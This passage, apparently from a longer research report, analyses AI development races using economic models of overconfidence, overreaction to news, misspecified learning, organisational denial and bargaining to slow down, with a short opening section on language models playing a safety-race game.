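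The models also differed in how they responded to rivals. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Experiments with language models are a poor substitute for experiments with people, because the researcher's wording can determine the result.

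Some models may be unable to reason about a rival at all. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Even level-1 reasoning requires a player to compare expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues ran this test only on Qwen, which was not among the seven models in the main comparison, so those seven may have understood the game much better.

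Like the human experiment, this one recorded moves rather than beliefs. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research on repeated games in which a language model could predict its opponent's pattern but did not immediately act on the prediction. Asking the model for its prediction before it moved improved its coordination and score.

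## Overreaction to news about the race

In the models so far, an optimistic developer overrates its lead or its safety by a fixed amount. But a developer's confidence may also rise and fall with the news, making it complacent after its own successful release and alarmed after a rival's. Economists model such swings with "diagnostic expectations", in which forecasts move in the right direction but too far. They developed this model mainly to explain booms and busts in lending and investment. Nobody seems to have applied it to an AI race, so the calculations about AI below extend the published model.

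### Why people overreact

The model builds on the representativeness heuristic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often judge how common something is by how typical it seems. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) uses the example of hair colour. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide. Dark brown hair is five times as common as red hair in Ireland, but red hair comes to mind when people think of the Irish because it is much rarer elsewhere. As a result, they overestimate how many Irish people have red hair.

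Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *What Comes to Mind*, trace such mistakes to selective memory. In 1972 the American politician George McGovern, who was courting Jewish voters in New York, ordered a kosher hot dog and a glass of milk, although kosher rules forbid combining meat and milk. Suppose a voter had thought there was a 50% chance that McGovern was qualified for office. If 95% of candidates, good and bad, don't know the rules, his order reveals little, and in their example the voter should lower the estimate only to about 45%. But the voter pictures a qualified candidate as someone who knows Jewish customs and an unqualified one as someone who doesn't. A voter who thinks only of these two types puts McGovern's chance of being qualified at 4%.

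### The formula

To turn this into a theory of forecasts, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer compare the situation after the latest news with the situation that people had expected. An outcome comes to mind easily if the news has made it more likely. They multiply the true probability of each outcome by

(probability given the news ÷ probability without the news)^θ

and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The parameter θ (the Greek letter theta) measures the strength of the bias, and at θ = 0 people are rational. In the hair example, where the comparison is between Ireland and the world, a θ of 0.9 raises the estimated share of redheads in Ireland from 10% to 37%.

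When surprises follow a normal distribution, the bias shifts the whole forecast up or down without changing its spread. The average forecast becomes

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast).

Both rational forecasts are for the same future date, so the term in brackets is the revision that the latest news justifies. If the news justifies raising a forecast by 10, a person with a θ of 0.9 raises it by 19. If nothing unexpected happens in the next period, the revision is zero and the person's forecast is rational again. Good and bad surprises cancel out over time, so the errors they cause do too, unlike the errors of a constant optimist.

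### How strong the overreaction is

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer estimated θ at 0.91 from professional forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the American government. They advised caution because they had only 64 quarters of data and had to assume a simple pattern for the underlying economy. In *Real Credit Cycles* (2025), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues obtained almost the same number from managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings and compared it with several earlier estimates.

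| Data | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|
| Professional forecasts of credit spreads | 0.9 |
| Analysts' forecasts of American companies' long-term earnings growth | 0.9 |
| Perceptions of risk inferred from stock prices | 1 |
| Professional forecasts of several economic indicators | 0.5 |
| Managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings | 0.9 |

A θ of 1 means that people react to news twice as strongly as they should. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) treats a θ of 1 as a reasonable summary of the early estimates. The agreement among the five studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bordalo worked on four of them.

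Of these groups, the managers most resemble the head of an AI laboratory. *Real Credit Cycles* uses 9,666 yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2018 and finds that managers whose companies were doing well tended to earn less than they had forecast. When a company's investment was one standard deviation higher, its earnings in the following year fell short of the forecast by an additional 10.5% or so of its tangible assets. The comparison controls for permanent differences between companies, so the result can't be explained just by some managers always being too hopeful.

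These errors can help explain why lending booms end suddenly. After good news, companies borrow and invest too much, and lenders charge too little for the risk. Their optimism then fades even if no bad news arrives. In the model in *Real Credit Cycles*, a small fall in productivity reduces investment much more after good times than in normal times. The model also reproduces the jump in American credit spreads from 1.6% before the 2008 financial crisis to 4.5% during it, with a fall in productivity close to the one that occurred. A version with rational expectations produces almost no jump. However, the model overstates the correlation between companies' investment and their debt, which is 0.81 in the model and 0.10 in the data.

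### A changing lead

Suppose a developer's lead shrinks by 20% each period, apart from surprises. The lead was 7.5 months last period, so the developer expected it to be 6 months now and 4.8 months next period. Instead it is only 3 months now, perhaps because the rival has released a surprisingly good model. The rational forecast for next period falls by 2.4 months, from 4.8 to 2.4. A developer with a θ of 0.9 lowers its forecast by a further 0.9 times that drop and expects a lead of 0.24 months, or about a week.

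If the lead turns out to be 9 months instead, the rational forecast is 7.2 months and the diagnostic one is 9.36. The developer now expects its lead to grow, although leads in this example usually shrink.

Overreaction distorts the developer's view of unlikely outcomes even more. Suppose the surprises have a standard deviation of 3 months. After the bad news, the developer thinks it has a 47% chance of being behind in the next period, when the true chance is 21%. After the good news, it puts this chance at 0.1% instead of the true 0.8%.

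The optimism can also disappear without any bad news. If the lead shrinks from 9 months to 7.2, as a rational developer would have predicted, the overreacting developer correctly forecasts 5.76 months for the next period. If the lead shrinks slightly more, to 6 months, the forecast drops to 3.9. A rational developer's forecast would have fallen by 2.4 months, from 7.2 to 4.8, while the overreacting developer's forecast falls by 5.4. As in the lending booms, a small disappointment has a large effect because it follows excessive optimism.

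### Complacency, alarm and safety

The effect on safety depends on whether both developers overreact. Suppose complete safety takes 12 months of work, enmity is 1, and the leader moves first and bases its safety level on its forecast of the lead. If both developers see the same news and have θ = 0.9, the published safety formula gives these results.

| Lead this period | Rational forecast | Diagnostic forecast | Risk if both are rational | Risk if both overreact |
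|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (bad news for the leader) | 2.4 months | 0.24 months | 80% | 98% |
| 6 months (no news) | 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 60% | 60% |
| 9 months (good news for the leader) | 7.2 months | 9.36 months | 40% | 22% |

Overreaction makes the race more dangerous after bad news and safer after good news. Here the two effects cancel out, but they don't if the leader would have taken every precaution even without overreacting. At an enmity of 0.6, a rational leader is already fully careful after the good news, so overreaction can't make the race any safer, but it still raises the risk after the bad news from 67% to 97%.

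Good news also raises the risk of disaster if the leader overreacts to it and its rival doesn't. At an enmity of 1, the leader does 9.36 months of safety work when its true lead is only 7.2 months. The rival can overtake it by doing just under 2.16 months of safety work, which raises the risk from 40% to 82%. In this case, overreacting to either good or bad news makes disaster more likely, even though the leader's forecasts are right on average.

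Overreaction to news differs from constant lead optimism, in which each developer overrates its own position. When two developers overreact to the same news about the gap, one becomes too confident and the other too pessimistic, so they still agree about who is ahead and by how much. But private news can make both too confident. Suppose two developers are level and each secretly makes a breakthrough worth 3 months. Rational developers would each expect to be 2.4 months ahead in the next period, since neither knows about the other's breakthrough. Developers with a θ of 0.9 would each expect to be 4.56 months ahead.

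A developer can also have both biases. If the leader in the example always adds 2 months to its forecast and overreacts, it expects a lead of 2.24 months after the bad news, which is nearly correct, and 11.36 months after the good news. Someone who checked its forecasts only after setbacks would conclude that it had good judgement.

### When to talk, and when a promise lapses

Overreaction affects when rivals are willing to negotiate. After good news, the leader expects to win comfortably and sees little need for an agreement to slow down, while its rival overestimates how far behind it is and may be eager for one. After bad news, the leader worries and the rival expects to catch up soon. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. If that moment follows a run of American successes, both sides may overestimate the American lead, and China might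 accept terms it regrets a few months later.

Developers that overreact to news become more realistic when little news arrives, unlike developers that are always optimistic. Both sides are then more likely to judge the gap between them correctly, so calm periods are better for negotiating lasting terms. It isn't clear how long the calm would have to last. *Real Credit Cycles* finds signs that managers still overreact to news from the previous year or two, but a frontier AI company rarely goes two months without news about its competitors.

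Promises that depend on a developer's lead can lapse because of a temporary scare. Anthropic's commitment to delay a dangerous model ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic overreacted as in the example, it might think after one piece of bad news that its lead was almost gone, when the rational forecast was still 2.4 months. The promise could stay in force until a second assessment some weeks later, but a rival that really had caught up could use those weeks to overtake.

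Governments face a similar problem when they limit their own borrowing. In *Sovereign Risk under Diagnostic Expectations*, Niemann and Prein (2024) model a government that borrows from foreign investors, with numbers based on Argentina. They compare a fixed cap on debt with a rule that restricts borrowing when investors demand high interest rates. Those rates reflect investors' mood as well as the real risk. Niemann and Prein find that the second rule has to be looser than it would be with rational investors, but still works better than the fixed cap because it adapts to circumstances. This is an argument for using conditional promises despite their weakness.

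They also find that the government's beliefs matter more than its lenders'. Making only the government rational would give the country over 80% of the benefit of making everyone rational, while making only the lenders rational would give it none. If AI races are similar, reducing developers' overreaction would help more than reducing stock market investors' overreaction. But a government can choose to borrow less whatever others do, while a developer in a race also has to respond to its rival.

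Very little research applies diagnostic expectations to games. *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024) defines an equilibrium for traders who each see a private signal and the market price, overreact to what they learn, and choose how much to buy. No one seems to have applied diagnostic expectations to contests, arms races or races to develop a technology. Anyone who does will have to decide whether the players know that their rivals overreact. A laggard that knew the leader overreacted could time its announcements to cause complacency or panic.

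### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

The release of DeepSeek R1 looks like a real case of alarm after bad news. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released this reasoning model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. On 27 January, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, which reduced the company's value by nearly $600 billion. The same day, President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

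Amodei gave a calmer assessment that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that V3, the model on which R1 was based, was about as good as American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. If he was right, the release gave much less new information about the American lead than the reaction suggested. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the day after their fall, and by July the company was worth over $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

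This is only weak evidence of overreaction. Nvidia's shares fell partly because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, a separate concern from America losing its lead. The shares may have recovered later because of new information about demand rather than because investors corrected a mistake. Trump's remark doesn't reveal how large he thought the lead was before or after the release, and politicians have reasons to sound alarmed. Amodei supports export controls and had an interest in showing that they weren't failing. A proper test would compare the same people's forecasts of the American lead, made before and after R1, with a later measurement of the lead.

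Investors may react unusually strongly to news of a new AI model. *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News* examines 24 types of corporate news, such as product launches and mergers, and finds that investors overreact more to the types that occasionally have extreme consequences. New AI models fit this description because most change little and a few change the whole industry.

### Whether overreaction is the rule

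In *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), Frydman and Frydman (2022) argue that overreaction follows from the comparison the theory assumes people make, not from the psychology behind the theory. Something is representative only in comparison with something else, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote that no general definition of representativeness was available. Researchers can suggest a comparison to participants in an experiment, but nobody does this for investors or AI developers. Bordalo and his co-authors assume that people compare the present with what a rational forecaster would have expected one period earlier, and with this comparison people always overreact.

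Frydman and Frydman show that people can underreact to news when they compare the present with a mistaken model of the world that switches between two states. In a simpler version for the changing lead, the developer compares its situation with a mistaken model in which leads never shrink. With a θ of 0.9 and equal uncertainty in the correct and mistaken models, it forecasts 0.62 times the current lead, while the rational forecast is 0.8 times. It then expects a lead of 1.86 months after the bad news and 5.58 after the good news. These forecasts are 3.7 months apart, compared with 4.8 for a rational developer and 9.1 for one with ordinary diagnostic expectations. The developer is too pessimistic in both cases and reacts too little to the news.

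The argument shows that the representativeness heuristic alone doesn't imply overreaction. It doesn't settle whether people overreact in practice, and defenders of diagnostic expectations can point to the managers' predictable disappointments. *Real Credit Cycles* also cites two experiments on memory that support the choice of comparison.

The evidence from forecasts is mixed, though. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that when professional forecasters raised their average forecast of American inflation, they usually hadn't raised it enough. *Real Credit Cycles* itself mentions research that found a form of underreaction in stock analysts' forecasts.

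Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer reply that an average forecast can move too little even when each forecaster overreacts, because each has only part of the information. For example, suppose some news justifies raising a forecast by 10 points, but only four in ten forecasters hear it. If those who hear it raise their forecasts by 19 points, the average rises by only 7.6. In their research, individual forecasters overreacted when predicting most of the economic indicators studied. If they are right, a laboratory run by a few people who follow the same news is likely to overreact, while a government that combines the views of many agencies may be slow to respond.

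The pattern may also change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a summary of a 2025 working paper by Frydman and Tabor, re-examines American inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and finds that the underreaction Coibion and Gorodnichenko reported was statistically significant only from 1972 to early 1974. Frydman and Tabor think the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee, so even rational people make systematic errors for a while, and those errors then change. Frydman and Stillwagon, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, also reject both rational expectations and a fixed pattern of mistakes.

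This objection is particularly serious for AI. The formula assumes that people have learned the true pattern from experience, such as that a lead keeps 80% of its size, and then give too much weight to the latest surprise. Bond traders can learn such patterns from decades of data, but nobody has seen enough AI races to know how quickly leads shrink. A θ of 0.9 is therefore reasonable as an illustration, but it is not an estimate of how AI developers behave.

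Researchers could get such an estimate by asking developers every few months how large they expect their lead to be on a fixed future date. If developers overreact, the lead will tend to be smaller than forecast after they raise their forecasts, and larger after they lower them. If they are constant optimists, the lead will be smaller than forecast in both cases.

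## Why optimism survives experience and competition

An AI developer can keep overrating its lead or its safety because experience may not change its opinion of itself, and competition sometimes rewards optimists. Economists often defend rational expectations by arguing that mistaken beliefs don't last, since people learn from experience and those who don't learn lose out to competitors who do. If this always held, the developer would soon discover its mistake or fall behind.

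### Blaming the circumstances

Somebody who does worse than expected can conclude that they are less able than they thought, or that conditions were worse than they thought. Suppose a laboratory's output is the sum of its researchers' ability and outside conditions, such as how promising its field is. Ability is 10 and conditions are worth 5, but the laboratory's managers believe that ability is 12. They expect an output of 17, get 15, and conclude that conditions are worth only 3. From then on they expect 15 and get 15, so no later result gives them a reason to doubt their researchers.

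Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) analyse this kind of learning in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* and find that overconfidence does no lasting harm if only the combination of ability and conditions matters, because the managers estimate that combination correctly. Likewise, a developer that judges its lead by comparing finished products could overrate its researchers and still know how far ahead it is.

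Learning becomes harmful when the laboratory has to fit its plans to the conditions. Suppose it loses half a unit of output for each unit of error in its plans. After the first disappointment, the managers plan for conditions that are worse than the real ones. Output falls, which seems to confirm their pessimism, so they adjust the plans further in the wrong direction. They stop when they think conditions are worth 1, because they then expect 12 + 1 = 13 and get 15 minus half of their error of 4, which is also 13. If each unit of error instead reduces output by three quarters of a unit, they end up believing that conditions are worth −3, and output falls to 9. Learning therefore misleads the managers more when planning errors reduce output more.

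Underconfidence is much less harmful than overconfidence. Managers who think their researchers' ability is only 8 are pleasantly surprised by output and become too optimistic about conditions. But this optimism leads to planning mistakes, which lower output and so make the managers less optimistic. When each unit of error reduces output by half a unit, they estimate conditions at 6.3 and lose only 0.7 units of output, compared with 2 for the overconfident managers.

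Heidhues and colleagues assume that the overconfident person never lowers their opinion of their ability, so the model doesn't prove that overconfidence lasts. They defend the assumption with psychological research on people's reluctance to think less of themselves, and with studies of chief executives who remain overconfident despite constant scrutiny. They also show that someone who starts out unsure of their ability, but overestimates their own contribution, ends up with the same mistaken beliefs.

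Good forecasts therefore don't prove good self-knowledge. The managers in the example predict their average output correctly, so an auditor who checked only those forecasts would find nothing wrong.

### Settling on the best wrong answer

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys the general theory. When every explanation people consider is false, they usually still become nearly certain of whichever one best fits the data as more data accumulate. For example, suppose someone watching tosses of a fair coin considers only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% as possible chances of heads. They will settle on 60%. If they start with equal odds and see 50 heads in 100 tosses, they will already think 60% is about 800 times as likely as 30%.

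An observer who considers only 25% and 75%, which fit equally well, never stops swinging between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other. If they also consider 50%, they learn that it is the true value. More data therefore help a developer only if it already considers the true level of danger possible.

When people's actions affect what they observe, as the laboratory's plans do, economists call the stable outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results at least as well as any other explanation they consider. Esponda and Pouzo assume that people never suspect their list of explanations is incomplete, but note that many people know their models are only approximations. They add that research on how such people choose between models is still developing.

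### When two optimists learn together

Two overconfident people can make each other's mistakes worse. Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, describe two engineers who work on parts of the same project without knowing how good the project is. In a simple case of their model, each engineer's payoff is

ability + quality × (own effort + other's effort) + own effort × other's effort − own effort².

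If the quality is 4 and both engineers know it, each chooses an effort of 4. Now suppose each overrates their own ability by 6. Both find their payoffs 6 lower than expected and blame the project. If their efforts stayed at 4, they would spread this shortfall over their combined 8 units of effort and judge the quality to be 3.25, which is 0.75 too low. But each engineer works less when the project seems worse, and also when the other works less. The same shortfall is then spread over fewer units of effort, so they judge the quality to be lower still. They end up judging it to be 3 and each choosing an effort of 3. Leaving ability aside, each engineer's payoff falls from 32 to 24.

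In another of Ba and Gindin's examples, the errors shrink instead. Two venture capital firms invest in a new industry, and each earns a lower return when the other invests more. Both overrate their skill at picking companies, blame the industry for their disappointing results, and invest too little. But when one firm pulls back, the other invests more. The second firm's shortfall is spread over a larger investment, so it underrates the industry by less. AI laboratories that build on each other's published research resemble the engineers, while those that compete for the same customers are more like the investors.

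Ba and Gindin also find that a little overconfidence can leave both people better off. This happens when each person's effort benefits the other, as with precautions against a shared disaster. Both would normally do too little, and overconfidence leads them to do slightly more.

### Learning about a shared danger

*Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2023) describes the most striking failure of learning, which occurs in a pollution game. Two players repeatedly choose how much to produce. Each unit damages the environment by an unknown amount between 0.7 and 0.9, and the true value is 0.8. After every round, both players see a noisy measure of environmental quality, but not how much the other produced. A player's best choice is 1 minus the damage per unit, so two well-informed players each produce 0.2.

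One player's slight overoptimism about how clean the environment would be without production does little harm if both players know that they disagree about it. The optimist keeps finding the environment dirtier than expected and concludes that production must be very harmful. An optimist who overestimates the starting quality by 0.01 eventually puts the damage at about 0.83 and produces 0.17. The other player learns the truth and still produces 0.2, so the optimist pollutes less than a realist would.

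If each player instead assumes that the other shares their view, even the slightest optimism eventually causes learning to fail. Once one player thinks production is a little more harmful than the other does, that player cuts back and expects the other to do the same. When the other doesn't, the environment turns out worse than expected and the first player becomes more worried. The other player expects both to produce freely, so the environment turns out better than expected and that player worries less. One player ends up believing that the damage is 0.9 and the other that it is 0.7, and either of them may become the more worried one.

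Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) prove that learning fails if players underestimate their disagreement even slightly. But if both players are equally optimistic, they draw the same conclusions from what they see, predict each other correctly, and come close to the truth.

Learning fails in this way only if the danger and the belief in it have opposite effects on what people observe. When production is more harmful, the environment gets worse, but players who believe production is harmful produce less, which makes the environment better. AI seems to meet this condition, because a more dangerous technology causes more accidents, while developers who think it is dangerous are more careful and cause fewer. Suppose two laboratories can see the industry's accidents but not each other's precautions, and each assumes that everybody is as careful as it is. The careful one sees more accidents than it expected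 and concludes that the technology is very dangerous, while the careless one sees fewer than it expected and concludes that the technology is fairly safe.

This can happen only if accidents are common enough to learn from. With the noise in the pollution game, players would need about 625 rounds to estimate the damage to within 0.1 (one standard deviation) from their observations alone. The theory could therefore explain why laboratories draw different lessons from everyday failures, but it does not apply to a catastrophe that ends the race, because that would leave no series of observations to misread.

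Players with extreme beliefs might also notice that something is wrong. The worried player expects total production of 0.2 and damage of 0.18, but the actual damage is 0.32. Murooka and Yamamoto think repeated surprises might lead players to revise their whole view of the situation, and regard the result mainly as evidence that correct learning is fragile, not as a prediction that people will stay at the extremes.

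### When competition rewards optimists

A model of evolution that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011 gives a reason to doubt that competition will remove the optimists whom experience doesn't correct. In the model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight and each lose c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Neither can judge the other's strength accurately.

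Suppose one of them is slightly overconfident and the other is unbiased. In the simplest version of the model, the extra confidence changes the first one's decision in only two situations, which are equally common:

- It is stronger than its rival but has overestimated the rival. It now makes a claim it would have missed, and has to fight for the resource half the time. On average it gains r − c/2.
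- It is weaker than its rival but has underestimated the rival. It now gets into a fight and loses c.

Overconfidence is an advantage only if the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the loss from a fight. Below that level, an unbiased population can resist overconfident newcomers. The advantage also depends on uncertainty about the rival's strength. If both rivals could see exactly who was stronger, overconfidence would only lead to fights that the overconfident individual lost.

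The prize for building advanced AI may well be worth more than 1.5 times the money spent competing for it. But in this model only the two who fight bear the costs, and evolution works over many contests. An AI race could end in disaster for everyone, and such a race happens at most a few times. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why ambitious people tend to be overconfident than for predicting who will survive such a race.

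A wrong belief can also persist because of its effect on rivals. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) describes an equilibrium in which each player misjudges what the other will do, acts on that misjudgement, and couldn't do better with a different bias. The equilibrium requires that players are committed to their beliefs and that their rivals respond to those beliefs. Heller and Winter suggest that an ideology, a personality trait or a habit of reading one-sided news can commit a player to a belief. They find that wishful thinking, in which players expect more helpful behaviour from their rivals than they get, is stable in many common kinds of game.

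The table uses the Armstrong model to compare several mistaken beliefs in this way. It extends the earlier example of two teams with unknown capabilities, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1. One team has the belief shown, while the other judges everything correctly and knows what the first team believes.

| First team's belief | First team wins safely | Rival wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 50% |
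| The danger is 0.8 times its true size | 22% | 19% | 59% |
| The rival will take every precaution | 32% | 43% | 26% |
| The danger is 2.5 times its true size | 33% | 54% | 12% |

A team that expects a careful rival, or that overestimates the danger, takes more precautions. This lets its rival be more careful too, and both teams win safely more often than they would if the first team had correct beliefs. Underestimating the danger makes both teams worse off. If developers prospered according to how often they won safely, competition would therefore remove those that underestimate the danger.

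Of the three mistaken teams, only the one that underestimates the danger does better than its rival. It wins 53% of the races that end safely, so it looks better to investors and customers choosing between the two companies. Disasters wouldn't correct this impression, because they hurt both teams equally. Even when optimists fail, others may replace them, since optimists are also more likely to enter a race.

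Learning can help a bias spread. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers companies that overestimate how closely their rivals' information about demand matches their own. After good news about demand, such a company expects its rival to produce a lot, so at first it produces less. But the rival produces less than the company expected, and the price falls less than expected. The company wrongly concludes that extra production hardly affects the price, and it ends up producing more than a well-informed company would.

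This aggressive behaviour is profitable against well-informed companies, which respond by producing less. When the biased companies mostly compete with one another, restraint would be more profitable. Whether competition removes a bias therefore depends partly on who competes with whom. He and Libgober also show that well-informed players can sometimes resist every rival whose mistaken belief is fixed but lose to rivals who use a mistaken theory to learn from experience.

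### Denial inside an organisation

People may also avoid learning because the truth is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group whose members work on a joint project and enjoy looking forward to its success. When bad news arrives, each member can accept it or ignore it. Those who ignore it stay hopeful but keep working on a project they should have abandoned.

Whether each member accepts or ignores bad news depends on how the others' denial affects them. If a project is still worth something after bad news, colleagues who carry on regardless improve everyone's prospects. This makes the truth easier to face, so denial limits itself when it is useful. If carrying on makes a bad situation worse, the others' denial makes the truth more painful and more tempting to ignore, so harmful denial spreads.

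Suppose the project is worth H after good news and −L after bad news, and the chance of good news is q. Let d be the share of each member's result that depends on the others. Bénabou shows that the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some strengths of the desire for hope, if

(1 − q)(H + L) < dL.

If H and L are both 1, d has to exceed 20% when bad news has a 10% chance, and 80% when it has a 40% chance. So collective denial is easiest to sustain when bad news is rare and people's fates are closely tied. Bénabou concludes that the projects most at risk include new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster.

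An AI laboratory whose employees own shares in it fits this description well. Denial could also spread between laboratories, because a rival's recklessness worsens everyone's future and so gives each laboratory's staff another reason not to think about that future. Bénabou mentions global warming as a similar case, in which individuals depend heavily on others' choices and can't escape the consequences.

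In Bénabou's model, both realism and denial spread from leaders to subordinates, because leaders' mistakes affect their subordinates more than the other way round. Organisations can benefit from protecting dissenters in advance, even though everybody may later want to silence the person who brings bad news. Bénabou adds that optimism can be very useful when starting a company but can become dangerous once the company takes on projects with more at stake. A laboratory's early success is therefore a poor reason to trust its founders' optimism about more powerful systems.

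The evidence for this kind of denial is strongest for individuals. Bénabou cites two experiments in which people learned how they ranked on an intelligence test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. Similarly, mutual fund managers traded more confidently after a good year but no less confidently after a bad one.

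For whole organisations, Bénabou relied mainly on case studies and official investigations, and noted that nobody had yet formally studied such denial at the level of a company or market. Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis suggests that insiders believed their own optimism. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the boom than lawyers or analysts in other fields. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its shares on its last day, although they would have had good reason to sell if they had merely been deceiving their customers.

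### What experience can correct

Experience is an especially unreliable guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a developer believes that each release of a new model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1%. Even at the true risk, 50 releases have a 61% chance of passing without a catastrophe. A clean record is about 1.5 times as likely under the developer's belief as under the truth, so even an open-minded observer would move slightly towards the mistaken view. A single catastrophe would be evidence for the true figure, which makes it five times as likely, but that evidence might come too late.

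Frequent tests are far more informative. If a developer expects its model to pass a certain kind of test 90% of the time, but the model passes only 35 out of 50, that result is about 2,200 times as likely with a true pass rate of 70% as with one of 90%. The developer could still blame the tests, as the overconfident managers blamed conditions, but this is harder if it agreed beforehand on what the tests would measure, or if outsiders ran them.

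Lead optimism should therefore fade faster than safety optimism wherever developers can regularly compare their models with their rivals'. That may not make a race safer, because the safety optimism that remained would usually be the more dangerous kind.

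## Agreements to slow down between optimistic rivals

Developers that remain overoptimistic despite experience could still avoid a dangerous race by agreeing to slow down. Each has to prefer the agreement to racing, so a developer that overrates its chance of winning will ask for more in return for slowing down. Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars, which destroy things the two sides could have shared.

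### Dividing the prize

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to war. The same argument applies to an AI race. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each loses 0.15 by racing, whether or not it wins. If one has a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%, racing is worth 0.45 to the first and 0.25 to the second. These add up to only 0.70, so both would be better off splitting the prize without racing, as long as the stronger developer gets between 0.45 and 0.75.

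Optimism can remove this room for a deal. If both developers think they have a 60% chance, each wants at least 0.45. Together they want 0.90, so they can still agree. If both think they have a 70% chance, each wants at least 0.55, and no split can satisfy them because together they want 1.10. In both cases, the rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, which political scientists call mutual optimism. It prevents a deal only if the excess is larger than the developers' combined loss from racing, here 0.30.

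A shared risk of disaster makes racing less attractive to both developers. Suppose that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing and that an agreement would remove the risk. A developer that puts its chance of winning at p and the risk at r then expects p(1 − r) − 0.15 from racing. The table shows the total that the two developers would need from an agreement to give up racing. They can reach a deal if that total is below 1.

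| Each developer's estimate of its chance | No perceived risk | Perceived risk of 5% | Perceived risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.41 | 0.96 |

Two developers that each feel 90% sure of winning can still reach a deal if they perceive a 30% risk of disaster, but two that each feel 70% sure cannot if they perceive only a 5% risk. The second pair would have to perceive a risk above about 7%, or above about 3% if they consider a disaster as bad as the prize is good, rather than merely worthless. The more a developer overrates its chances of winning, the more danger it has to see before it will agree to slow down, so lead optimism and safety optimism reinforce each other.

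### Slowing down without sharing

Rivals can agree to slow down without dividing the prize. If both slow down in proportion, each can still expect to win. Suppose each developer thinks it has a 70% chance of winning at either speed, and that the slower race is safe. A developer that sees a 30% risk of disaster in the fast race gains 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of the prize's value from the agreement. One that sees a 5% risk gains only 0.035, so it will sign only if it expects to lose less than that from the delay.

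Lead optimism makes this kind of agreement more attractive, because a developer that expects to win has more to lose from a disaster. If the estimated chance of winning were 50% instead of 70%, the gains would be only 0.15 and 0.025. Safety optimism is still an obstacle, since a developer that sees no danger expects to gain nothing from going slowly.

However, a cap on computing power might let the laggard catch up, and two optimists would each think they were giving up a lead. If each expects the cap to reduce its chance of winning from 70% to 50%, it will sign only if it puts the risk of the fast race above about 29%. A state that expects to stay ahead may pass up a ban, as the United States did with multiple-warhead missiles around 1970. The slower pace that the four biggest laboratories endorsed in September should be easier to agree on if it preserves their relative positions than if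 it levels them.

### Whether rational rivals can both be optimistic

When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, a step certain to bring on a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated, according to *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020). Many historians and political scientists have used this kind of shared confidence to explain wars. But it isn't clear how rational rivals could both be so confident, since each should wonder why the other is willing to fight.

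*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates the problem with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Alice might want to play with a 4 or more, which beats most rolls. But Bob reasons in the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should play only with a 5 or a 6. Once Bob works this out too, a 5 can also only tie or lose, so each would play only with a 6. But two sixes tie, and because of the fee neither player wants a tie, so they never play, whatever they roll.

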